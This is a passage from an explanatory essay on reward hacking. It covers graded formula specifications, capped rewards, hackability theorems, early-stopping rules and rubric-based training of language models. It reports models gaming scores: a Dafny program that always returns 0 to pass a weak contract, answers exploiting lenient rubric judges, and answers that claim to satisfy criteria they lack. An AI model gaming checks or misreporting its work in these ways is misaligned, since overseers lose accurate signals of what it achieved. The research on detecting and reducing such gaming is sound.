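| Grid: reach one target | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grid: reach two targets in order | 2% | 95% | 100% |
| Grid: repeat that sequence three times | 0% | 40% | 100% |
| Grid: reach a target, avoid obstacles | 38% | 45% | 74% |
| Moving point: reach a target | 24% | 70% | 100% |
| Moving point: reach a target, avoid hazards | 0% | 14% | 0% |

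The reward for completion is enough when an agent often succeeds by chance, as on a small grid with one target, but it fails almost entirely once the agent has to do two things in order. The automaton recovers part of the signal, so it is a reasonable compromise.

Other comparisons make thresholds look worse than they are because the thresholds they test are too strict. Adalat and Belardinelli's true-or-false formula for the pendulum, as printed, counts it as upright only if the cosine of its angle is exactly 1. Their formula for the two-legged walker counts it as upright only if its graded degree of uprightness is at least 0.99, which allows its body to lean by about a quarter of a degree. The graded versions of these formulas did much better, but probably in part because they replaced an almost impossible requirement with an achievable one. A true-or-false atom with a tolerance of 10 degrees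 would have made the comparison fairer.

Choosing among the trained policies by how many test runs each completes successfully avoids part of the trade-off, because the counts would show which policy is risky. This selection can't help if training on the margin has produced only risky policies.

### Choosing among states with full marks

The natural remedy for a particular bad state is to add a clause. "Never past 2.1" would stop the cart from overshooting, and "slower than 10 kilometres an hour near pedestrians" would slow down the car. Each clause handles a failure the designer has already thought of, but it also adds another atom with its own extremes. The margin of "slower than 10", for example, is highest when the car doesn't move. Under the minimum rule, each added clause can also hide progress on the others.

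None of these repairs ranks the states that already have the highest score. A cap makes that group larger by giving the same score to every state beyond it. A true-or-false threshold gives every satisfying run the highest score, and maximizing the probability of satisfaction doesn't distinguish between policies that always succeed. A new clause removes some states from the group but doesn't rank the rest. If a car that passes a child slowly and one that passes at full speed both get the highest score, an agent that cares only about the score has no reason to prefer the first.

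Ties are still much safer than a score that keeps rising. Under the printed Cartpole atom, more training pushes the cart towards the edge. Under the clipped atom, that push ends at the goal, and a cart that started in the middle of the track will probably stop soon after it reaches the maximum score. The tied state an agent ends up in depends on where it started and what was easy to learn, and both often favour ordinary behaviour. Extreme states become a danger again when another part of the score favours them over the states they tie with, as a reward for early arrival does for the speeding car. Designers can also limit the optimizer instead of the score, for example by making it choose at random from the best 1% of ordinary actions, an approach Demski and Garrabrant discuss.

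### Capping a hand-written reward

Weighted sums respond to the same treatment. In the arm's hand-written reward, −c₁d + c₂(o₁ + o₂), the goal term has a ceiling of zero but the obstacle terms have none, which is why the arm could gain by fleeing. A designer can cap each obstacle distance at some value b that counts as far enough:

R = −c₁d + c₂ · ( min(o₁, b) + min(o₂, b) )

If both obstacles are at least b from the goal, the reward at the goal is 2c₂b. Anywhere else it is at most 2c₂b − c₁d, which is lower. The goal is therefore the best position for all positive weights. Without the cap, this was true only if c₁ was more than twice c₂. In the earlier example, where fleeing raised the reward from 1.0 to 1.7, a cap of b = 0.5 leaves the reward at the goal unchanged and lowers the reward for fleeing to −1.5 + 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.5.

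This removes the exploit without any logic, but below the cap a gain on one term can still offset a loss on another. Moving the tip 0.3 closer to the goal and 0.2 closer to the centre of one obstacle can still raise the reward by 0.1, even if the tip ends up inside the obstacle. The minimum rule would lower the score to the obstacle's negative margin.

Hand-written rewards share the other problems. A bonus for a "successful grasp" needs some test for a grasp, and the mug on the wrist can pass that test as easily as it satisfies the atom. A capped term produces ties, just as a clipped membership function does. In Cartpole, the hand-written term handles the far end of the track better than the graded atom because its designers capped it and made it fall on both sides of the goal.

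Degrees do have the practical advantage of a declared range, which a term in a weighted sum lacks unless its designer supplies one. Before training, a program can compute every atom at the limits of the state space and report any value outside 0 to 1. This check would flag the Cartpole atom, because position 2.4 gives 1.2. However, it would accept the clipped atom, which gives the maximum degree of 1 to a cart at the edge of the track.

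## Does any theorem exempt an imperfect score from being gamed?

Each repair so far stops a known exploit but leaves others possible. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved that once an agent can act at random, practically any imperfect score can be raised in ways that make things worse. The proof extends to most graded specifications.

Write M(π) for the average return of a policy π under the score and G(π) for its average return under the intended goal. The score and the goal form a hackable pair if there are two policies, π and π′, with

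M(π′) > M(π) and G(π′) < G(π)

Switching from π to π′ then raises the score but does harm. The theorem covers the set of all policies that may choose their actions at random. On that set, a score and a goal form an unhackable pair only if they rank all policies in exactly the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same return. The result also holds for just the nearly optimal policies, or just the policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state.

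### Three policies and a coin

Suppose the robot arm has three policies, with score and worth both scaled to run from 0 to 1. The numbers are invented.

| Policy | Average score | Average worth |
|---|---|---|
| A: reaches the goal with the whole arm clear | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B: reaches the goal with its elbow in an obstacle | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C: stays where it started | 0 | 0 |

The score can be gamed even though it and the goal both rank A above B and B above C. An arm could toss a weighted coin at the start of each run, following A 60% of the time and C otherwise. This policy, D, averages 0.6 in both score and worth. Switching from D to B raises the score to 0.8 and lowers the worth to 0.4.

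Changing the numbers slightly doesn't help. Suppose each policy is a point on a graph, with its score on the horizontal axis and its worth on the vertical axis. Choosing among A, B and C by coin toss can produce any point in the triangle between them. Any triangle, however thin, contains two points where one has a higher score but lower worth than the other. To rule this out for the arm, B must lie exactly on the line from C to A, which requires B's score to be 0.4.

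Most learners train policies that don't remember a coin toss and instead pick each action afresh. In a hallway, tossing a coin once sends the agent left or right for good, while tossing it at every step makes the agent dither. For policies of this kind, Skalse and colleagues use visit frequencies. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times, discounted, that a policy takes action a in state s. Its return under a reward R is

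the sum over all s and a of R(s, a) · F(s, a)

Each policy is now a point whose coordinates are its visit frequencies, and its return under any reward is a linear function of that point. If a policy gives every action some probability, its frequencies can shift in every direction the environment allows. If the score and the goal increase fastest in different directions, some small shift raises the score and lowers performance on the goal. So if the score can't be gamed, the two directions must be the same, and because both functions are linear, they rank all policies the same way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem from a more general result, which also covers agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment.

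### Why a formula is no exception

The coin argument applies to graded specifications even though the theorem is about sums and these specifications take minima and maxima over a whole run. The argument only requires averaging over runs. A graded specification gives each run one score, however complicated the formula, so tossing a coin to choose between two policies gives the weighted average of their expected scores.

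For policies that don't randomize, one has to turn the formula into an ordinary reward. Adalat and Belardinelli do this with a monitor, a small machine whose registers store running minima and maxima. They combine the monitor's position with the environment's state and argue that an agent needs to know only this combined state to act optimally. But their definition of the combined state leaves out the registers. Suppose two robots are in equally messy rooms, but one room was cleaner earlier. Under "eventually clean", the robots receive different rewards even though their combined states are the same.

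Adding the registers to the state closes this gap, because the reward then depends only on the current enlarged state. If the agent receives the margin only at the end of a run, the state also needs a clock, and the reward is zero until the last step. The theorem assumes finitely many states, and adding the registers keeps the number finite because a minimum or maximum always equals one of the values it compares.

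The theorem applies whenever the designer can write the intended goal as a reward on the same enlarged state. If the goal depends on something the monitor doesn't store, such as whether the elbow has ever touched an obstacle, adding one more item of memory is enough for the theorem to apply. When it applies, a useful formula is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does.

This step can fail in several ways:

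- The goal may not be an average over runs. A designer may care only about the worst run, or may accept a policy only if it succeeds at least 95% of the time.
- The agent may not be able to see the monitor's memory. Its policies are then a thin slice of those on the enlarged state, and the visit-frequency proof needs a set with some volume.
- A real arm has infinitely many positions, which that proof doesn't cover. The coin argument does cover them, if the arm can remember the toss.

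None of these gaps makes a formula safe. A designer who wants reliable success has the kind of goal described in the first item, and training on the average margin can still favour a less reliable policy.

### A harmful switch exists, but does training make it?

The theorem proves only that a harmful switch exists. Training may never make that switch, and the harm may be tiny. In the example, an arm trained to the highest score ends at A, which is also the best policy. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and call their own definition arguably too strict. The definition also covers cases that are no cause for concern, such as a dishwashing robot that fails to find a low-scoring policy that would solve climate change.

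*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a condition under which training does make a harmful switch. It studies models trained on answers that a program accepts or rejects. The reward is the share of answers that are correct plus the share that are wrong but accepted. If correct answers fall from 50% to 45% while accepted wrong ones rise from 10% to 20%, the reward rises from 60% to 65%. If this happens even once during training, the policies just before and after it form a hackable pair.

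The size of the harm can be measured with a definition from *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which calls two models of an environment ε-exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite ways, each by more than ε. The definition also works for a score and a goal on a common scale. In the arm example, the largest disagreement is 0.2, between D and B. If B scored 0.41 instead of 0.8, the score would still be hackable, but the largest disagreement would be 0.005, which is too small to matter much.

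Neither a formula nor a weighted sum will match a complicated goal exactly, so both will almost always be hackable. Whether a score is hackable at all therefore can't settle the dispute about graded specifications.

### Fewer policies, fewer distinctions

The theorem doesn't apply to a finite list of policies. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone outscores cleaning the other two rooms. A score that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot follows one of eight fixed plans, one for each combination of rooms it could clean.

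That safety disappears if the robot can act at random. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, its average score is 0.5 and its average worth is 1.5. Cleaning only the attic raises the score to 1 and lowers the worth to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that for any goal and any finite list of policies, some imperfect score is neither constant nor hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on one line. The proof doesn't show that any particular formula is safe. It is most relevant when someone chooses between finished agents, such as a set of 20, because most learners pass through random policies while they explore and so aren't limited to a finite list.

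The most natural kind of unhackable score is what Skalse and colleagues call a simplification. It ties some policies that the goal ranks differently, but it never reverses their order and never separates policies that the goal ties. A true-or-false formula seems to do just this, because it ignores small differences on either side of its limit. But tying states is not the same as tying policies, as an adaptation of one of their examples shows:

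| Where the arm stops | Formula | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the goal | 1 | 1 |
| Just inside the limit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Just outside the limit | 0 | 0.1 |

The formula never ranks a worse position above a better one. Yet an arm that always stops just inside the limit scores 1 and is worth 0.5, while an arm that stops at the centre half the time and just outside the limit otherwise averages a score of 0.5 and a worth of 0.55. The harm is small, but the score and the worth are still a hackable pair.

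### Stopping before the goal suffers

Another way to avoid gaming is to limit the optimization. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measure how far a proxy is from the true reward by the angle between the directions in which the two increase in the space of visit frequencies. At an angle of 0, both rank all policies identically.

The experiments used small environments, including grids, cliffs and trees, each with a random true reward. Ten proxies shifted step by step from the true reward towards an unrelated one. As optimization pressure increased, the true return first rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This isn't an estimate of how often human designers run into this problem, since people don't pick rewards at random.

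The true return can fall because of the geometry of the possible visit frequencies. They form a solid with flat faces, because probabilities can't go below zero. Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is below 90 degrees, the true return rises too. When training reaches a face, it can only continue along it, which may lower the true return while still raising the proxy. With each further change of direction, the proxy rises less over the same distance, so the risk of lowering the true return grows.

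Their stopping rule follows from this picture. Suppose the designer knows that the angle is at most θ, and that a training step makes an angle φ with the proxy's direction. In the worst case the true direction is a further θ away, so the true return can't fall as long as φ + θ is at most 90 degrees. This is the same as

cos φ ≥ sin θ

and cos φ is the proxy's gain divided by the distance moved, if the proxy's reward vector has length 1. With θ = 30 degrees, sin θ is 0.5. A step of length 0.4 that raises the proxy by 0.3 is safe, because 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. If it raises the proxy by only 0.1, training should stop.

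The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it is pessimistic. On average, stopping early lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The loss was smaller when the angle θ was small. The guarantee no longer holds if the designer sets θ too low, and the designer can't get θ from a formula alone because it also depends on the goal.

### Scores that work for ordinary behaviour

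Designers usually judge a score by the behaviour they know. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build this into their definitions in *Correlated Proxies*. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy to have a positive correlation r with the true reward in the situations that policy visits. They call the proxy hackable if an optimal policy for it earns less true reward than the base policy does. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than that of Skalse and colleagues, because it compares the optimized policy with a single baseline instead of comparing every pair of policies.

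In one of their simulations, a few self-driving cars join human traffic, and the proxy is average speed. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. Cars trained on the proxy block the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flows freely while the cars on the ramps stay stuck.

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained agents with a penalty for visiting situations at rates very different from the base policy's. The table gives the median true return over five training runs, with the traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

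| Task | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented hacking in all four tasks. It achieved about 84% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the traffic task, but only about 11% in the pandemic task, where the better policies probably look less like the base policy. These results are for the best of several penalty strengths, and a designer would have to measure the true reward to choose the strength this way.

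Penalizing unusual actions worked less well than penalizing unusual situations. In the insulin task, a policy that gives only slightly less insulin each time can still push the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, work out the worst true return that a given correlation allows. Let g be a policy's gain in the proxy over the base policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under the base policy. Let χ² be how far the visits have shifted, which is the average, over the new policy's visits, of the new frequency divided by the old, minus 1. A policy that spreads its visits evenly over a third of the base policy's visits has χ² = 3 − 1 = 2. The gain in true return is at least

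r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

With r = 0.8 and g = 1, the bound is 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 when χ² is 2, so the policy is sure to be an improvement. If the policy concentrates on a fifth of the visits, χ² is 4 and the bound drops to about −0.24, so the same proxy gain could come with a loss.

The correlation doesn't limit the reward in situations the base policy never visits, and the bound doesn't cover policies that visit them. A formula and a weighted sum may both correlate well with the goal in ordinary runs, but one may fail much worse than the other in an unusual state.

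### "Less exploitable" as a quantity

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, distinguishes three quantities that could count as a score's exploitability: the largest gap between score and worth among all available policies, the gap that a particular optimizer finds, and the largest fall in worth during training. A large gap may be harmless if the score is off by the same amount for every policy. The gap also depends on the score's units, so it is a poor way to compare a margin in metres with a weighted sum.

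A better measure of the available harm is the lowest worth among policies that reach a given share of the highest score. For the arm, the worst policy with a score of at least 0.8 is B, with a worth of 0.4. If B's score were 0.41, the worst such policy would be a mixture of A and B with a worth of about 0.80. By this measure the second score is much less exploitable, although both are hackable. In a small environment, linear programming can compute these figures exactly, because score and worth are both linear in the visit frequencies.

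Measuring the harm that training actually causes requires experiments. Researchers can scale worth from 0 to 1 and record how far it falls below its earlier peak at each level of pressure, counting the untrained policy as a possible peak. The height of the peak also matters, because a constant score is unhackable but useless. So for a given task, learner and amount of training, one score is less exploitable than another if its agents lose less worth after the peak and their peak is at least as high.

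Some recent test environments make such counts possible. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses text games where researchers can verify each exploit. Most of the five language models tested hacked more often as the tasks got harder, so a comparison of two scores has to hold difficulty fixed.

For graded specifications and hand-written rewards, researchers would need to measure four things on the same tasks:

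- the correlation of each score with the goal, over the same ordinary runs
- the angle between each score and the goal, on one enlarged state that contains the monitor's memory for both
- the lowest worth that each score allows at a given share of its maximum
- the fall in worth as training continues

Karwowski and Laidlaw and their colleagues measured some of these quantities, but not for temporal formulas. Osei's cleaning room would be a convenient place to start, because it was deliberately designed with a difference between looking clean and being clean, and that difference can be measured exactly.

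## What happened when explicit criteria were optimized hard in language models?

Few experiments have optimized strongly against a graded temporal formula. The closest evidence comes from reinforcement learning with language models, where the model writes an answer to a prompt and receives a score for the whole answer. Researchers have based this score on program contracts, which state formally what a program must do, and on rubrics, which list criteria in ordinary language.

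| Score | Meaning of each criterion | How one finds out whether it holds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded temporal formula | exact | calculation from measurements | margin or degree |
| Program contract | exact | proof checker | pass or fail, sometimes with partial credit |
| Rubric | ordinary language | another language model, called the judge | usually the weighted share of criteria met |

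Like a formula, a contract has an exact meaning, but it mostly lacks a formula's graded scores. A rubric gives graded scores, but they depend on a judge and are usually added up across criteria, as in a hand-written reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had already optimized language models hard against a less explicit score. The score came from a reward model, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. The researchers used a larger reward model's scores in place of human judgments, so they could measure the goal at every level of optimization. This goal score rose at first and then fell, while the training score kept rising. When they generated n answers and kept the highest-scoring one, the goal score followed the curve d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β). Here d measures the distance from the original model, and α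 and β are fitted constants. Regressional Goodhart with independent normal errors cannot explain the fall, because the expected goal score would then keep rising with the training score.

### Programs that satisfy a weak contract

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in proof checker. Its contracts consist of preconditions on a program's inputs and postconditions on its outputs, and the checker tries to prove that the postconditions hold for every permitted input. For an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a small language model on 618 Dafny exercises and tested it on 265 others. Each exercise had an English description, a contract and an empty program for the model to fill in. A program scored 1 if the checker proved it correct, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 otherwise. Changing the contract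 or switching off the checker also scored 0.

The average test score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. This score includes partial credit of 0.1 for programs that built but were not proved correct, so the checker proved between about 53% and 58% of the programs correct. The lower figure assumes that all the other programs built, in which case a proved share of v gives a score of v + 0.1 · (1 − v). The upper figure assumes that none of them did.

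Some of this improvement came from weak contracts. In the exercise "Cowbell Packing", the only postcondition was that the result must be at least 0, and the model wrote a program that always returns 0. The proof was valid, but the program did not solve the exercise. In another exercise, the contract defined a function for the remaining area of a farm, ab − a − b + 1, and required the result to equal that function's output. The model's program just called the function. This program was correct, so whether it counts as gaming depends on the intended goal. Tan wanted the model to learn to work out the algorithm itself.

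Tan also saw the model settle on templates that build reliably, which partial credit for building can favor. If an ambitious program passes with probability p and otherwise fails to build, its average reward is p. A template that always builds but never passes gets 0.1, which is more whenever p is below 10%. Partial credit helps a model learn before it can write passing programs, but it can also discourage attempts at hard proofs.

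Tan found these patterns by inspecting answers to five test exercises throughout training, and did not estimate how common each pattern was. Tan's later filtering gives a rough idea of how many contracts were unsuitable. A stronger language model rated 2,334 Dafny tasks on difficulty, how well the contract matched the description, and how much of the solution the contract revealed. Of these, 1,149 passed. Among the 677 tasks from the same source as the original exercises, 196 passed, although some of the others may have failed only because they were too easy.

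On the filtered tasks, the small model's average test score peaked at 24.7% and ended at 9.7%. The training score fell too, so the model wasn't raising its score at the goal's expense. If 97% of its programs built, it could have scored 9.7% without writing a single correct one. Tan then trained a larger model that could read the checker's error messages and make up to four attempts. The share of exercises it solved rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. Comparing 9.7% with 31.1% mixes the effects of a larger model, more attempts and a different measure, and neither figure shows how often the models gamed the remaining contracts. The error messages probably helped little at test time, since 87 of the 90 successes in Tan's test logs came on the first attempt.

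A proof checker cannot detect a weak contract, because it only compares the program with the contract. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *SpecRL* that a contract whose only postcondition is "true" passes for any program. They train models to write contracts for existing programs and score each contract that passes the checker by the share of wrong outputs it rejects. In one example, a program finds the largest number in a list. The postcondition "at least as large as every element" allows the answer 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. That contract rejects one of four wrong outputs and scores 0.25, while a stronger one that also requires the answer to be in the list rejects three and scores 0.75.

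A designer could test a temporal formula in the same way, by counting how many bad runs it rejects. But Huang and colleagues create wrong outputs by altering the outputs of a finished program that they treat as correct. Before training, a designer has no finished agent whose runs could be altered, and would have to think up the bad runs.

### Rubrics that a judge misreads

A rubric for a medical question might have 20 or 30 criteria, such as "recommends seeing a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days". In the standard form described in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), a judge scores each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of these scores. Shan and Shao stress that rubrics are texts, so their wording and even formatting can change the scores.

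An answer can score too high because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two causes. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, once with a weak judge grading its answers and once with a strong one. A panel of three leading models from different companies checked the answers against the same rubrics. On answers from before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and the strong judge agreed on 92% of both.

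Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Topic | Judge in training | Share of new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | weak | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | weak | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | strong | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
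| Science | strong | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the model increasingly produced answers that the judge wrongly credited. Two larger models showed the same increase in medicine. On HealthBench, a separate set of medical questions with physician-written rubrics, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end.

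Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 wrongly awarded credits by cause. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some. In 35%, the judge credited something that the answer implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted something only loosely related to the criterion. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder exploit, in which a model's answers increasingly claimed to satisfy the rubric even when they lacked the derivation it required.

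Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a rise and fall like the one Gao and colleagues had seen. They trained models with a weaker judge and regularly tested them on other questions with both that judge and a stronger one. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak. By then, many answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists.

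Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each training step. With half left out, the largest model's average score from the stronger judge late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2% in medicine, and 57.4% instead of 50.4% in science. Peak scores barely changed, and the science score still fell by 16 points after its peak, so the method reduces the decline but doesn't stop it. The stronger judge also graded by rubric, so it could have missed faults that no criterion mentioned.

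If each criterion stays in with probability 1 − f, the expected weighted sum, before dividing by the total weight, is 1 − f times the full sum. Leaving out criteria therefore doesn't change which answers score highest on average, but it does add noise, especially for answers that lead because of a single heavily weighted criterion. With a formula, however, keeping one of two clauses at random and scoring it by its margin would make the expected score the average of the two margins. Success on one clause could then make up for failure on the other, which the minimum rule prevents.

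### Requirements missing from the rubric

A better judge does not help if the rubric omits something important. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare a model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

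The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that require an answer to contain something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those about avoiding faults carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of satisfied criteria from 27.6% to 42.5% for required content and lowered it from 51.6% to 49.6% for avoiding faults. It is easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could be misleading or bloated. Mahmoud and colleagues present this explanation as a correlation because they did not train on altered rubrics.

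Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) did alter the reward in *Eat Your Precision*, using the same collection of medical rubrics. The last column shows how often a strong model, judging without a rubric, preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's.

| Training reward | Average answer length | Preferred to the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 2,432 | – |
| Weighted share of criteria | 9,195 | 3.1% |
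| Same, plus "necessary" and "factually correct" as criteria | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Same as the second row, with more weight on faults to avoid | 9,106 | 8.5% |
| Coverage combined with precision | 3,533 | 68.0% |

Adding the missing requirements to the list barely helped, probably because an answer that failed them lost only a small part of the total. The successful reward measures precision, the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct. It combines precision P with rubric coverage R as

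2PR / (P + R)

This is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either value is low. An answer with a coverage of 0.9 and a precision of 0.1 scores 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. When Ryu and colleagues used the ordinary average instead, precision rose slightly, from 53.2% to 55.3%, but coverage fell from 32.5% to 26.2%.

### Groups of criteria that must all hold

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the weighted sum more directly by changing how criteria combine without changing their wording. The study trained small models on medical questions and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

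Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in text.

The alternative sorts the criteria into two to five groups and gives credit for a group only if all its criteria hold. For true-or-false criteria, this applies the minimum rule within each group and then adds the groups' scores. Grouping changes how much a model gains from meeting an easy criterion. In a sum of four equally weighted criteria, a model that goes from never meeting one criterion to always meeting it gains a quarter of the total. If the four form a group and each of the other three holds independently half the time, it gains only 0.5³, or an eighth. If the others each hold 90%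 of the time, it gains 73%. The model therefore gains most by completing a group it has nearly satisfied.

The table gives averages over three training runs per reward.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
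| Groups that must all hold, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the same list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that voids it | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| Everything rewritten as a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points of appropriateness that the weighted sum had lost, and coverage also rose. Shorter answers and different weights made almost no difference. This supports the idea that a model can game a score more easily when a high mark on one criterion makes up for a low mark on another. Partial credit for each group and a single overall score from the judge worked about as well, so the result doesn't show that all-or-nothing scoring is best, and the researchers don't claim that it is. In all of their successful rewards, no criterion earns a fixed amount on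 its own.

They blame the remaining loss on the sum across groups, but the single-group result makes that doubtful. With only one group, a high score in one group can't offset a low score in another, yet appropriateness was 17 points below the untrained model's. This variant did give a weak learning signal, because in about two thirds of the sets of answers the learner compared, every answer got the same reward. Other causes, such as errors by the judge or requirements missing from the list, could also explain the gap.

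Under the weighted sum, appropriateness also fell in science and dialogue, but it rose by 16 points in writing. In science, grouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the rewritten groups. Judges without a rubric disagreed about the medical answers. In the comparisons with a clear winner, one preferred the untrained model to the model trained on rewritten groups 33% of the time, and another 80% of the time.

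The researchers could see part of the problem before training by editing the untrained model's answers and scoring them again. Naming a relevant medical item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped score by 0.3. Deleting the key advice lowered either score by less than a point, no more than a harmless paraphrase did. A designer could test a formula the same way, by removing the most important part of a successful run and checking whether the score drops.

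Giving more weight to neglected qualities can also help, even if the scores are still added together. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that conciseness declined during training while the total rubric score rose. They sorted the criteria into broad qualities, compared answers on each quality separately, and gave every quality equal weight. This raised the average score late in training from 67.4 to 72.5 on a benchmark of general conversation. The improvement was smaller in medicine, where the rubrics were already more balanced.

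### Which of these exploits would exact semantics remove?

Exact semantics would remove the errors in which a judge overlooks part of a criterion, since a program that computes "A and B" always checks both. It would also make empty claims of success useless, because a robustness margin does not depend on what an agent says about its own behaviour. The judge's other errors could return in a different form. To replace a judge who decides whether an answer "explains the risk", a designer would need a way to measure explaining, and a model could exploit that measurement, just as a robot could exploit a sensor for "grasped" by hooking a mug over its wrist.

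It is unclear how many of the wrong credits came from loose wording. The strong judge still gave some, so ambiguous criteria may be partly responsible, but the panel that identified them can also make mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel's members agree with human experts about as well as experts agree with each other. Separating the effect of loose wording from the judge's errors would require making the criteria more precise and training again with the same judge. A formula has no ambiguous wording, but its designer may have to leave out requirements that are hard to state exactly.

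Missing requirements are just as much of a problem when the specification is a formula. "The result is at least 0" has only one meaning, and Tan's model exploited it anyway. A judge that gives an overall score may even have an advantage here, because it can mark down an answer for a fault that nobody listed, which a formula can't do.

The results on aggregation favour graded specifications the most, because the rubrics that failed worst were weighted sums. But Dafny contracts join their postconditions with "and", and this did not protect the exercises whose contracts were too weak. Partial credit is also a risk with margins, because an average margin can rank an arm that always narrowly misses its goal above one that usually reaches it. Training would then favour the arm that never succeeds, much as Tan's reward could favour a program that builds but never passes.
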